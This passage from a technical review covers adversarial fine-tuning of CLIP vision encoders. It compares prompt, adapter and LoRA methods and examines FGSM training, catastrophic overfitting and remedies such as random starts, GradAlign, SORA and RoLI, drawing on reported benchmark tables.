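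The stability check looks easy to evade. If an attacker can find a misclassified image whose embedding moves by more than 20% under noise, the defence will add only the noise, and noise alone gave 3.9% accuracy at 1/255. Raising the threshold to 40% would make this harder because the defence would counterattack many more images, but these would include many more clean ones. In Xing's tests, average clean accuracy fell to 47.8% at that setting, below the FARE encoder's 51.0%.

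## Training only prompts, adapters or low-rank updates

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole vision encoder, and keeps everything else fixed. It saves storage and some memory, but much less time than you might expect from the number of parameters trained.

### What there is to train

A vision transformer turns an image into a list of vectors, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of blocks. ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens (49 patches and the class token), 768 numbers per token and 12 blocks. CLIP's matching text encoder uses 512 numbers per token. There are five main options:

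- A visual prompt is a learned addition to the input that is the same for every image. It can be a frame of pixels around the picture or a set of extra tokens.
- A learned text prompt replaces "a photo of a" with vectors that don't have to correspond to real words.
- An adapter is a small two-layer network inserted into a block.
- Bias-only tuning changes just the constants that the layers add to their outputs.
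- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix.

In LoRA, the new weight matrix is W₀ + BA, where W₀ is the original and only A and B change. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 4, A is 4 by 768 and B is 768 by 4, so training adjusts 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so the encoder's output is unchanged at first. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ once, and the encoder then runs as fast as before.

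The counts below follow from the encoders' dimensions. The sizes of the pixel frame, adapters and LoRA matrices are only examples.

| What is trained | Example | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vision encoder | ViT-B/32 | About 88 million |
| Pixel frame | 30 pixels wide, on a 224 by 224 image | 69,840 |
| Visual tokens | 100 at the input | 76,800 |
| Text prompt shared by all classes | 16 vectors | 8,192 |
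| Separate text prompt for each class | 16 vectors for each of 1,000 classes | 8.2 million |
| Tokens in both encoders | 2 per block in 9 blocks, with a projection from image to text in each | 3.6 million |
| Adapters | One per block, with 64 hidden units | 1.2 million |
| Biases | All in the vision encoder | About 100,000 |
| LoRA | Rank 4, on every weight matrix in the vision encoder's blocks | 660,000 |

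"A few learned prompts" can therefore mean anywhere from a few hundred to several million parameters. In the row for tokens in both encoders, the visual tokens have only 13,824 parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the projections that turn them into text tokens.

### Visual prompts with TeCoA's loss

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, visual prompts beat full fine-tuning only when the loss made no use of text. On the project's code page, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, list scores for three of the four combinations of loss and method, except the one with visual prompts and no text:

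| Defence for ViT-B/32 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 6.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, standard adversarial training | 18.5 | 10.6 |
| Visual prompts, TeCoA's loss | 53.0 | 32.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, TeCoA's loss | 56.0 | 38.2 |

The page doesn't give the test radius, but its example commands train at 1/255.

Full fine-tuning without text in the loss gained 4 points of robustness but lost 46 points of clean accuracy. This fits the earlier argument that such fine-tuning can move the image embeddings further from the text embeddings than a visual prompt can.

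Training only visual prompts achieved 80% of full fine-tuning's gain in robustness with about a thousandth as many trained parameters. But clean accuracy was 3 points lower than with full fine-tuning. Freezing the weights evidently doesn't prevent forgetting if the prompt changes how the encoder processes every image.

Large visual prompts also slow the encoder. The example command adds 100 tokens. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) criticizes TeCoA for using 200. With 200 extra tokens, ViT-B/32 processes 250 tokens instead of 50, so every attack step, update and later classification takes roughly five times as much computation.

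### Text prompts for an encoder that is already robust

In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) froze both encoders and learned only the text prompt. Their method, adversarial prompt tuning (APT), uses the current prompt to attack each image with three PGD steps, then updates the prompt vectors to reduce the loss on the attacked images.

Changing a text prompt moves the class embeddings, and so the boundaries between classes, but it doesn't change how far an attack can move an image's embedding. Better boundaries help if attacked images' embeddings stay fairly close to where they started, but not if an attack can push them almost anywhere. Li and colleagues therefore started from encoders that TeCoA had already made robust. They found that neither APT nor the two alternatives they tested could effectively make ordinary CLIP robust.

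They tested ViT-B/32 on 11 datasets, learning a separate prompt for each dataset. At a radius of 4/255, the averages were:

| Method on top of TeCoA | Clean, 16 images per class (%) | Robust, 16 images per class (%) | Clean, all images (%) | Robust, all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts (no training) | 33.0 | 10.3 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Visual prompt | 32.7 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 13.1 |
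| New classification layer | 51.5 | 22.9 | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| APT, shared prompt | 51.1 | 20.2 | 54.9 | 24.8 |
| APT, separate prompt for each class | 54.2 | 20.7 | 59.4 | 27.0 |

("All images" means 100 per class for ImageNet.) APT more than doubled robust accuracy on the tuned datasets, but an ordinary classification layer did at least as well under attack. APT had higher clean accuracy than the classification layer and did better with very little data. With one image per class, the shared prompt scored 11.4% under attack, while the classification layer scored 8.5%, below the hand-written prompts.

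The shared prompt is also the only version of APT that works with new class names. Li and colleagues tuned a shared prompt on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets, where average robust accuracy rose from 10.4% to 12.1%. Much of that gain came from Oxford Pets. Without that dataset, the average rose by only 1.1 points.

Separate prompts for each class also did worse on new kinds of images. After tuning on 16 ImageNet images per class, they scored 4.8% under attack on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 8.0% for the shared prompt and 7.2% for the hand-written ones.

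Robustness tests of learned prompts should assume an attacker who knows the prompts. In tests on ordinary CLIP, Li and colleagues found that an attack was almost always strongest when it used the same prompt as the classifier. Attacking with a nonsense prompt instead raised the measured robust accuracy by up to 3.3 points.

### Sixteen images per class

Zhou and colleagues start from the ordinary CLIP and train tokens in both encoders. Their method, few-shot adversarial prompt learning (FAP), uses 16 images from each ImageNet class, or 16,000 in total, which is about 1% of the training set. The visual tokens go through a learned projection to produce the text tokens, so the two sets change together. With p(x) and p(z) for the class probabilities on the clean and attacked images, the loss is

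L = −log p_y(x) + λ · [cos(φ(z), φ(x)) + 1] · KL(p(x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL divergence, which the attack is designed to increase, keeps the attacked image's probabilities close to the clean ones. Unusually, the bracket falls as the clean and attacked embeddings become less similar, whereas FARE and LAAT pull them together. Zhou and colleagues argue that forcing the embeddings to match reduces accuracy, and that only their relation to the text has to stay the same.

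That is possible when there are few classes. Ten class names span at most ten dimensions of a 512-dimensional embedding space, so an embedding can change in the remaining directions without affecting any class probability. ImageNet's 1,000 class names normally leave no such direction. An encoder trained this way seems a poor choice for tasks that use the whole embedding.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, also put tokens in both encoders and combine a loss on clean images with a KL term. They see overfitting to the small training set as the main problem, so they add a penalty for departing from the frozen CLIP's predictions and adjust its weight according to how reliable the model is. On ImageNet, they report beating the previous best method by 16.9 points in clean accuracy and 7.5 points in robust accuracy, averaged over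 training sets ranging from one image per class to the full data.

The most recent of these methods, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, adds attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. Feng, Wu and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, build the map for an image in three steps:

1. Measure how closely each patch matches what the class token is looking for in the last block, using the cosine similarity between the class token's query vector and the patch's key vector.
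2. Calculate how much each channel of that block's attention output affects the match with the text.
3. Multiply the two by the patch's own values and add up the channels, which gives one number per patch.

They make a similar map for the words in the prompt. Training penalizes errors on clean and attacked images, as well as differences between the clean and attacked versions of both maps. Attacking only the image also changes the text map, which Feng and colleagues present as a key finding. But the text map would almost have to change, because step 2 uses the gradient of the image-text similarity, which depends on the image embedding.

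They trained on 16 images per ImageNet class with two-step PGD at 1/255, and tested with 100-step PGD. Leaving out ImageNet, the averages over the ten other datasets are:

| Method (ViT-B/32) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 | 4.5 |
| TeCoA's visual prompts | 43.6 | 13.7 |
| Tokens in both encoders, plain adversarial training | 47.5 | 24.1 |
| FAP | 47.3 | 24.4 |
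| Feng and colleagues | 49.2 | 24.8 |

Adding text tokens seems to matter much more than the choice of loss. The last three methods differ by at most 0.7 points under attack, while visual prompts alone score 10 points lower.

The loss matters more in a second test, where Feng and colleagues trained on half the classes of each dataset and then tested on both halves:

| Loss | Trained classes, clean (%) | Trained classes, attacked (%) | New classes, clean (%) | New classes, attacked (%) |
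|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 60.4 | 30.7 | 46.2 | 20.3 |
| With clean images | 69.1 | 35.7 | 51.7 | 23.4 |
| With the image map | 69.3 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 24.2 |
| With the text map as well | 70.7 | 38.2 | 55.7 | 25.4 |

The clean images account for 5.0 of the 7.5 points of robustness gained on trained classes and 3.1 of the 5.2 gained on new ones, although Feng and colleagues describe this effect as slight. The maps add the rest. In TGA-ZSR's ablation, most of the robustness also came from a term for clean images.

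Another approach learns the prompt at test time. *TAPT* (2024) adjusts the prompts for each incoming image so that the image's statistics match ones computed in advance on ImageNet, which removes the need to tune for each task. In the supplement to the conference version, *TAPT* (2025), robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 1.4% without prompts to 49.9% with two tokens and 53.4% with four, then fell to 48.1% with eight. Such high scores need the same caution as those of Xing and colleagues' counterattack, because the prompts change after the attacker has made the image.

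### Low-rank updates

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) trains the LoRA matrices A and B on attacked images. It sets them up using clustering and an alignment step, and learns an extra factor that controls how strongly they adapt the model.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) applies LoRA to all the weight matrices in both of CLIP's encoders. Its algorithm, AdvCLIP-LoRA, keeps a perturbation δ from one iteration to the next. Each iteration takes one gradient step to make δ more harmful, projects it back within the radius, and then updates A and B on the perturbed images.

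As written, the algorithm averages the gradient over the batch and applies the same δ to every image. That makes the attack weaker than in ordinary adversarial training, where each image gets its own worst change. A single change can't be worse for every image than the one designed for it, so

max over δ of E[L(x + δ)] ≤ E[max over δ of L(x + δ)]

Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches, in a number of iterations proportional to 1/g², a point where the gradient is no larger than g. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, which means each attack has a single best solution. Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs ended at many different points, so real networks don't satisfy this assumption. Ghiasvand and colleagues also acknowledge differences between the algorithm they analysed and the one they ran.

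They report much better robustness to FGSM and PGD attacks on eight datasets, with little loss of clean accuracy. When they compared their method with prompt methods at 16 images per class, they took those methods' scores from another paper, so differences in training or testing could explain some of the advantage.

### What these methods save

Storage is the clearest saving. At four bytes per number, a full ViT-B/32 vision encoder takes about 350 MB, the LoRA example 2.7 MB and a shared text prompt of 16 vectors 33 kB. Someone with 100 tasks could store one encoder and a small file for each task.

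The saving in memory is smaller. AdamW needs a gradient and two running averages for every trained weight. These take about 1 GB when the whole encoder is trained, and training only prompts avoids nearly all of that. But the attack still needs a gradient for the pixels, so the GPU must store many intermediate results from every block.

Few-shot training saves a lot of time because it uses fewer images. Five epochs on 16,000 images with two attack steps take 240,000 forward-backward passes, or 320,000 if the clean images need their own pass, compared with 38 million for the original TeCoA run. Training fewer parameters on the same images saves little time, since making the attacks takes most of the time.

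If the encoder is fixed and the attack always uses the same hand-written prompt, a program can make the attacked images once and reuse them throughout training. Li and colleagues found this much less effective than attacking the current prompt.

Learning a text prompt can even add computation, because the prompt changes after every update and the text encoder then has to process all the class names again. TeCoA encodes them only once. On ImageNet, an update to a learned prompt with 128 images and three attack steps would take 512 passes through the vision encoder and 1,000 through the text encoder. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that prompt methods typically train much more slowly than methods that change the weights.

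### Prompts and full fine-tuning at 1/255 and 4/255

At 1/255, learned prompts can come close to full fine-tuning on some unseen datasets. Three datasets appear in both Feng and colleagues' results and the TeCoA results from *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which used the same size of encoder:

| Robust accuracy at 1/255 (%) | Prompts, 16,000 ImageNet images, PGD | Full fine-tuning, all of ImageNet, AutoAttack |
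|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| EuroSAT | 11.5 | 13.1 |

The prompts were tested against an easier attack, so the comparison favours them slightly. They are far behind only on pets, a subject that ImageNet covers in detail, which suggests that having fewer training images hurts them as well as having fewer trainable parameters. Feng and colleagues didn't test a fully fine-tuned encoder. Training one on the same 16,000 images would separate the two effects.

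The evidence for prompts is much weaker at 4/255. Li and colleagues' results at that radius depend on a fully fine-tuned encoder, and the prompt added only 1.7 points on unseen datasets. Choosing a better encoder can matter more. With APT tuned on ImageNet, Li and colleagues' TeCoA encoder scored 40.3% on clean ImageNet images and 12.2% under attack. With ordinary prompts, Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoder of the same size scored 51.1% on clean images and 14.8% under a stronger attack.

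Prompts give large gains at 4/255 on the task they were tuned for, though a new classification layer gives similar gains. Robustness at the larger radius may need more capacity. A few prompt tokens can change which of the encoder's existing features affect the prediction, but if an attack disturbs nearly all of those features, the encoder has to learn new ones.

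## Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting in pretrained vision transformers

Training with FGSM is the obvious way to reduce the compute needed for adversarial fine-tuning, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses its resistance to PGD partway through training. The risk grows with the perturbation radius and probably also depends on whether the starting weights are already robust.

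### How the loss surface bends

FGSM's single full-length step works well if the loss keeps rising along the way. But training lowers the loss only at the end of that step, and a network can lower that loss without becoming robust if its loss rises partway through the step and falls again before the end.

Let t be the fraction of the full step, and suppose that the loss on one image has become

L(t) = 0.1 + 8t(1 − t)

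With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means the model misclassifies the image. FGSM goes straight to t = 1, where the loss is back at 0.1 and the model classifies the image correctly. PGD with steps a quarter as long reaches t = 0.5, where the loss is 2.1, and stays there because the gradient is zero. The image is easy to attack, but FGSM's single step overshoots the perturbations that would fool the model.

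The same thing happens whenever the loss curves downwards strongly enough. Write g for the gradient at the clean image x, p for the signs of its entries and H for the matrix of second derivatives. For a step of size α,

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. If pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at

α* = ‖g‖₁ / (−pᵀHp)

and returns to its starting value at 2α*. So once α* drops below half the radius, FGSM produces images that are easier for the model than the clean ones. Their loss is already low, so training on them hardly changes the weights, and the model rarely recovers by itself.

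In real networks, the FGSM direction can fail as well as the step length. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Its robustness collapsed around epoch 13, so they followed the training update by update from epoch 12. The network stayed robust for the first 140 updates. Over roughly the next 250, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero, and moving an image along the FGSM direction stopped causing many errors at any distance. Short steps became more damaging than long ones only after that, and the most harmful step was then about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255.

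Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in a network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network learns to resist particular step sizes rather than the whole range up to the radius.

### Detecting the collapse

When catastrophic overfitting occurs, accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. Anyone who monitors training only with the attack used to make the training images would therefore think the model had improved.

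Clean accuracy is not a reliable warning of catastrophic overfitting either. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term and trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 85.2% on clean images but 0.0% under PGD. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an FGSM-trained network scored only 16.0% on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

The collapse is easy to detect with a multi-step attack. PGD accuracy falls on the training images too, so the check doesn't need a separate test set. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, the network that would otherwise have ended with 0.0% robustness scored 38.9% under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

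One check per epoch is too few for a short CLIP run, because FARE makes about 10,000 updates per epoch and a collapse can take only a few hundred. Checking one batch every 100 updates would add roughly 3% to the computation of single-step training. Saving the weights at each check would mean that a collapse wastes only the most recent updates.

Teymourian and colleagues propose an even cheaper signal, which they call PertAlign. It is the cosine similarity between two gradients with respect to the pixels:

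cos(∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ))

Here x′ is the image after a small random change, and δ is the change that the single-step attack adds. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack, and getting the second during the weight update takes almost no extra computation. If the loss is nearly linear, the two gradients point the same way and the value is close to 1. In one CIFAR-10 run, the value began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. That is enough time for a program to switch to a stronger attack, but too little for a person to intervene.

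### Random starts

The simplest remedy is to start the step from a random point within the radius. Wong and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a small residual network and an attack of 50 PGD steps with ten restarts. The average change in the table is calculated from the starting point and step size, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Training attack | Average change per pixel value | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
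|---|---|---|---|
| From the clean image, step 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| From a random point, step 8/255 | 6/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| From a random point, step 10/255 | 6.9/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| From a random point, step 16/255 | 8/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Seven-step PGD | Varies | 82.5 | 50.7 |

With a step of 16/255, every pixel value ends up at the edge of the permitted range wherever it started, so the random start has no effect on the size of the change. The network then collapses as it does with plain FGSM. Wong and colleagues argue that training images need changes of every size up to the radius. If every value moves by exactly 8/255, the network can become robust to changes of that size but remain vulnerable to smaller ones.

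Random starts seem to help more by varying the size of the change than by making the average change smaller. The table fits both explanations, but Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli distinguished between them by keeping the random start and no longer cutting the result back to the radius. With a step of 8/255, the change to each pixel value along the attack direction then varies evenly between 0 and 16/255, so the average is 8/255 again. The network didn't collapse, its robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the method worked up to 11/255 instead of 8/255.

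Random noise can still fail on other datasets. N-FGSM, a 2022 method, uses larger noise and skips the final clipping step. On PathMNIST, a dataset of small tissue images in nine classes, Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.9% accuracy for N-FGSM under AutoAttack at 8/255. With the same settings, it scored 15.5% on the 100 ImageNet classes, so a remedy that works on one dataset may need to be checked with PGD on another.

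### GradAlign and adaptive steps

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, tries to keep the loss surface from bending in the first place. It adds this term to the training loss:

λ[1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))]

where η is random noise within the radius and λ sets the strength of the term. If the gradient points in the same direction throughout the permitted range, the sign of each entry stays mostly the same too, so taking one large step is almost as good as taking several small ones.

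Reducing this term takes extra computation because it requires calculating how the gradients change with the weights. Zhao and Bagchi measured 51% more training time than with plain FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues also argue that GradAlign restricts the network more than necessary, because it encourages gradients to agree in random directions, whereas the loss only needs to be smooth along the direction the attack follows.

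Their own method, SORA, adjusts the attack instead of penalising the model. It uses the gradients from the previous batch to estimate the loss's curvature and, from that, the best step size α*. Each pixel value then gets a random step between zero and α*. When the loss curves more sharply, α* shrinks, which keeps the attack from overshooting the region where it does damage. On PathMNIST, SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack and 45.6% under ten-step PGD. Without the calculated step size, the PGD score fell to 17.2%.

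These remedies all come from work on training whole networks, mostly small convolutional ones. A pretrained transformer may not need them, at least if earlier training has made it robust.

### FGSM against seven-step PGD

Zhao and Bagchi tested this with two transformers of similar size, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, both already adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets, nearly always for 20 or 40 epochs, using either FGSM without a random start or seven-step PGD. Each comparison covered four choices of what to train: all weights, only the last layer, biases or adapters.

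FGSM took about a quarter as long as PGD. The table shows how much robust accuracy changed when FGSM replaced PGD, averaged over the four choices. The test attack was ten-step PGD at the training radius.

| Change with FGSM (points) | Swin-B, 4/255 | Swin-B, 8/255 | ViT-B/16, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | −0.35 | −1.04 | −1.46 |
| Stanford Dogs | +0.33 | −1.15 | −1.60 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.40 | −1.10 | −1.73 |
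| CIFAR-10 | −0.85 | −2.08 | −2.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.67 | −1.60 | −1.96 |
| Average | −0.39 | −1.39 | −1.85 |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in exchange. For Swin-B, the average gain was 0.35 points at 4/255 and 1.21 at 8/255. This looks more like training against a slightly weaker attack than like overfitting. Weakening the attack has much the same effect as choosing a smaller radius. Zhao and Bagchi also compared the pixel changes from the two attacks and found that as the radius grew, the changes became less similar and FGSM became relatively weaker.

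The averages include methods that freeze most of the network, whereas TeCoA and FARE train the whole vision encoder. When all the weights of Swin-B were trainable, replacing PGD with FGSM lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.05 points across datasets at 4/255 and 0.95 at 8/255. At 4/255, the change ranged from a loss of 0.97 points on CIFAR-10 to a gain of 1.97 on Stanford Dogs.

Ten-step PGD should expose a complete collapse, but it could miss smaller weaknesses. Zhao and Bagchi therefore ran the full AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each of two datasets:

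| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | PGD, all weights | FGSM, all weights | PGD, average of four methods | FGSM, average of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, 4/255 | 32.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Dogs, 8/255 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Flowers, 4/255 | 64.6 | 64.9 | 58.6 | 58.1 |
| Flowers, 8/255 | 43.1 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 41.1 |

With all weights trainable, FGSM is ahead in every row, but only by three to nine images out of 1,000, which is best treated as a tie. These results rule out the kind of collapse in which accuracy falls to near zero under stronger attacks.

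The remedies made no useful difference either. On Caltech256 at 8/255, plain FGSM and FGSM with GradAlign both averaged 53.7% robust accuracy over the four methods. Adding a random start gave 53.3%. GradAlign adds training time without improving robustness when there is no collapse to prevent.

### Larger radii and peak scores

Zhao and Bagchi raised the radius on Caltech256 until FGSM failed. These are Swin-B's robust accuracies at each radius:

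| Radius | All weights, PGD (%) | All weights, FGSM (%) | Last layer, PGD (%) | Last layer, FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| 8/255 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| 12/255 | 40.9 | 37.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 16/255 | 34.5 | 24.5 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| 24/255 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| 32/255 | Not reported | Not reported | 10.9 | 5.0 |

The training curves for full fine-tuning show catastrophic overfitting already at 12/255. In the table, the failure seems to start only at 16/255, where FGSM falls ten points behind. The earlier overfitting does not appear there because each score comes from the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy on the test images, so a model that does well for a while and then collapses is scored before the collapse.

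Choosing the best epoch amounts to early stopping on the test set. At 12/255, a model trained for the full planned number of epochs could be much worse than its score in the table. At 8/255 and below, the Caltech256 curves stay steady to the end of training, with no collapse after the peak.

Training only the last layer never led to a collapse, even at 32/255. This is probably because the frozen layers still respond to pixel changes in the same way and the last layer can only combine their outputs differently, so training it can do little to change the shape of the loss surface around each image. Zhao and Bagchi likewise suggest that training fewer parameters acts as regularisation. Bias-only training stayed stable up to 16/255 and adapters up to 12/255, which fits that idea.

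A stable model isn't necessarily useful. At 32/255, the last-layer model withstood PGD on only 5.0% of the images after FGSM training and 10.9% after PGD training. FGSM no longer finds strong enough attacks at such a large radius, even without catastrophic overfitting.

### Robust linear initialisation

Full fine-tuning usually begins with a new last layer whose weights are random. Its early errors cause large, poorly directed updates throughout the network, which may damage the network's robust features. Robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which Hua and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the last layer on attacked images before training all the weights.

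RoLI needs two rounds of adversarial fine-tuning, so a faster attack saves time twice. Zhao and Bagchi tried every combination of FGSM and PGD on Stanford Dogs. The table adds their results for a single round, all with Swin-B and ten-step PGD as the test:

| Last layer first | Then all weights | Robust at 4/255 (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 64.6 | 36.6 | 749 |
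| PGD | FGSM | 64.6 | 35.5 | 465 |
| FGSM | PGD | 65.7 | 37.4 | 466 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 64.6 | 35.3 | 182 |
| Skipped | FGSM | 41.3 | 23.8 | 113 |
| FGSM | Skipped | 69.0 | 33.4 | 69 |

Using FGSM instead of PGD in both rounds lowers the score by at most 1.2 points and takes less than a quarter of the time. The choice of attack matters far less than the starting values of the last layer. With FGSM and all weights trainable, RoLI adds 23 points at 4/255 and 12 at 8/255.

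In the last row, however, stopping after the first round at 4/255 gives a higher PGD score than going on to train all the weights. Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, so the pretrained features probably suit it unusually well and further training can easily make them worse. But PGD also overestimates the robustness of the last-layer model, which drops from 69.0% to 54.3% under AutoAttack. There are no AutoAttack scores for RoLI. It would beat the last-layer model on that test if its score fell by less than about ten points.

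TeCoA and FARE have no randomly initialized last layer, so RoLI is more relevant when adding a new classification layer to a robust encoder than when fine-tuning CLIP itself.

### The role of the starting weights

To show that fine-tuning is more stable than training from scratch, Zhao and Bagchi trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from scratch on Caltech256 with FGSM at 8/255. It ended with almost no resistance to PGD. But the fine-tuning runs used a different type of network, and their starting weights were robust as well as pretrained, so we can't tell from this comparison whether pretraining alone would have prevented the collapse.

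FGSM has an obvious advantage when fine-tuning starts from robust weights instead of the original CLIP, which lacks their protection against small changes. Earlier training against attacks at 4/255 has already reduced the damage these changes can do, so the loss around each image should be fairly smooth. A short fine-tuning run then only has to preserve that smoothness.

Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023), in *Blacksmith*, provide a useful contrast. They trained a 12-layer ViT-B for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested it with 30-step PGD. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs at 8/255:

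| Training attack | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | CIFAR-100, robust (%) | Hours for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.9 ± 14.1 | 16.4 ± 11.6 | 4.0 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.2 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 10.5 | 4.0 |
| N-FGSM | 31.4 ± 22.2 | 15.6 ± 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Two-step PGD | 43.5 ± 0.1 | 23.4 ± 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Blacksmith | 42.1 ± 0.6 | 22.3 ± 0.4 | 3.9 |

The large standard deviations come from runs that either worked or failed completely. An average of 9.9 with a deviation of 14.1 fits two runs at zero and one at about 30%. The N-FGSM result on CIFAR-10 fits one run at zero and two at about 47%, and 47% would be better than two-step PGD. A researcher who ran N-FGSM once could easily conclude that it was the best method in the table.

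Salmani and colleagues describe their runs as fine-tuning but don't name the starting weights. Their two-step model reached 90.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, whereas Zhao and Bagchi report that a transformer trained adversarially from scratch on the same dataset had reached only 26% accuracy on its training images after 40 epochs. The *Blacksmith* models therefore probably started from pretrained weights. If those weights came from ordinary, non-robust pretraining, which seems likely, then such pretraining doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting at 8/255.

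The training settings matter too. With a different learning-rate schedule, FGSM with a random start fell from 43.2% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 in all three runs. The number of parameters may also matter, because N-FGSM worked consistently on the smaller ViT-Small and reached 45.8%. So the starting weights alone can't explain the difference between these results and Zhao and Bagchi's. Isolating the effect of the starting weights would require fine-tuning the same transformer from ordinary and robust weights with identical settings.

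Blacksmith avoids the collapse by mixing two kinds of update. For each batch, it randomly uses either FGSM through the whole network or a two-step attack through roughly the first half, which takes about as long. The two-step batches update only that first half. The aim is to stop a disturbance early, because later layers can't easily correct it once it has spread. In an N-FGSM run that collapsed at epoch 8, the second half of the network suddenly began amplifying disturbances much more in the same epoch. This is consistent with the design but doesn't show which half caused the failure.

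### How many steps does CLIP need?

Neither Zhao and Bagchi nor Salmani and colleagues tested single-step training with CLIP's text prompts or with FARE's embedding target. Their results can still help in choosing the number of attack steps. FARE uses ten steps because of an untested suspicion that short training runs need stronger attacks.

Results from training without pretrained weights give that idea some support. Wong and colleagues measured how many epochs a small network needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Seven-step PGD took 10 epochs, while FGSM with a random start took 15. But each PGD epoch took longer, so PGD needed 17.5 minutes in total and FGSM only 6.3.

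A fair comparison with FARE's ten-step attack should therefore give a single-step attack more epochs. With the same number of passes, the single-step run could last 11 epochs instead of two. TeCoA's two schedules fit the idea that epochs can replace steps, since the longer run with fewer steps was just as robust at 1/255. However, extra epochs also add updates, which could move the encoder further from the original CLIP and lower its clean accuracy.

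At a radius of 1/255, the common two-step recipes are close to single-step ones. If the attack starts from the clean image and each step is 1/255, the first step moves every pixel value to the edge of the permitted range, exactly as FGSM does, and the second either leaves it there or returns it to its original value. TeCoA encoders trained with two steps at this radius were still fairly robust under AutoAttack, even though they started from CLIP's ordinary weights. So a weak training attack can work for CLIP when the radius is very small.

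The evidence at 2/255 and 4/255 is less direct. Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet in 15 epochs, using single-step attacks from a random start. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts was 43.4% at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. A slower method that reuses each batch several times reached 43.3% and 31.1%. Single-step training can work on ImageNet at the radii used for CLIP, even when the starting weights aren't robust. However, this was a convolutional network, and the *Blacksmith* results are a reason for caution with transformers.

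FARE can't use plain FGSM because the gradient of its loss is zero at the clean image when training starts. The attack would leave every image unchanged, so the encoder would never begin to learn robustness. A random start fixes this, but a single gradient computed at a random point may still give a poor attack direction.

Two-step PGD may be the best compromise for a first attempt. In Salmani and colleagues' timings, it took only 39% longer than FGSM, while ten-step PGD took more than four times as long. Across two datasets and five radii from 8/255 to 16/255, only one of 30 two-step runs appears to have collapsed, judging by the standard deviations, and it was at the largest radius. Each step was half the radius, which gave better results than steps of the full radius. For CLIP at 4/255, that would mean taking two steps of 2/255 and occasionally running multi-step PGD to check that the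 encoder is still robust.

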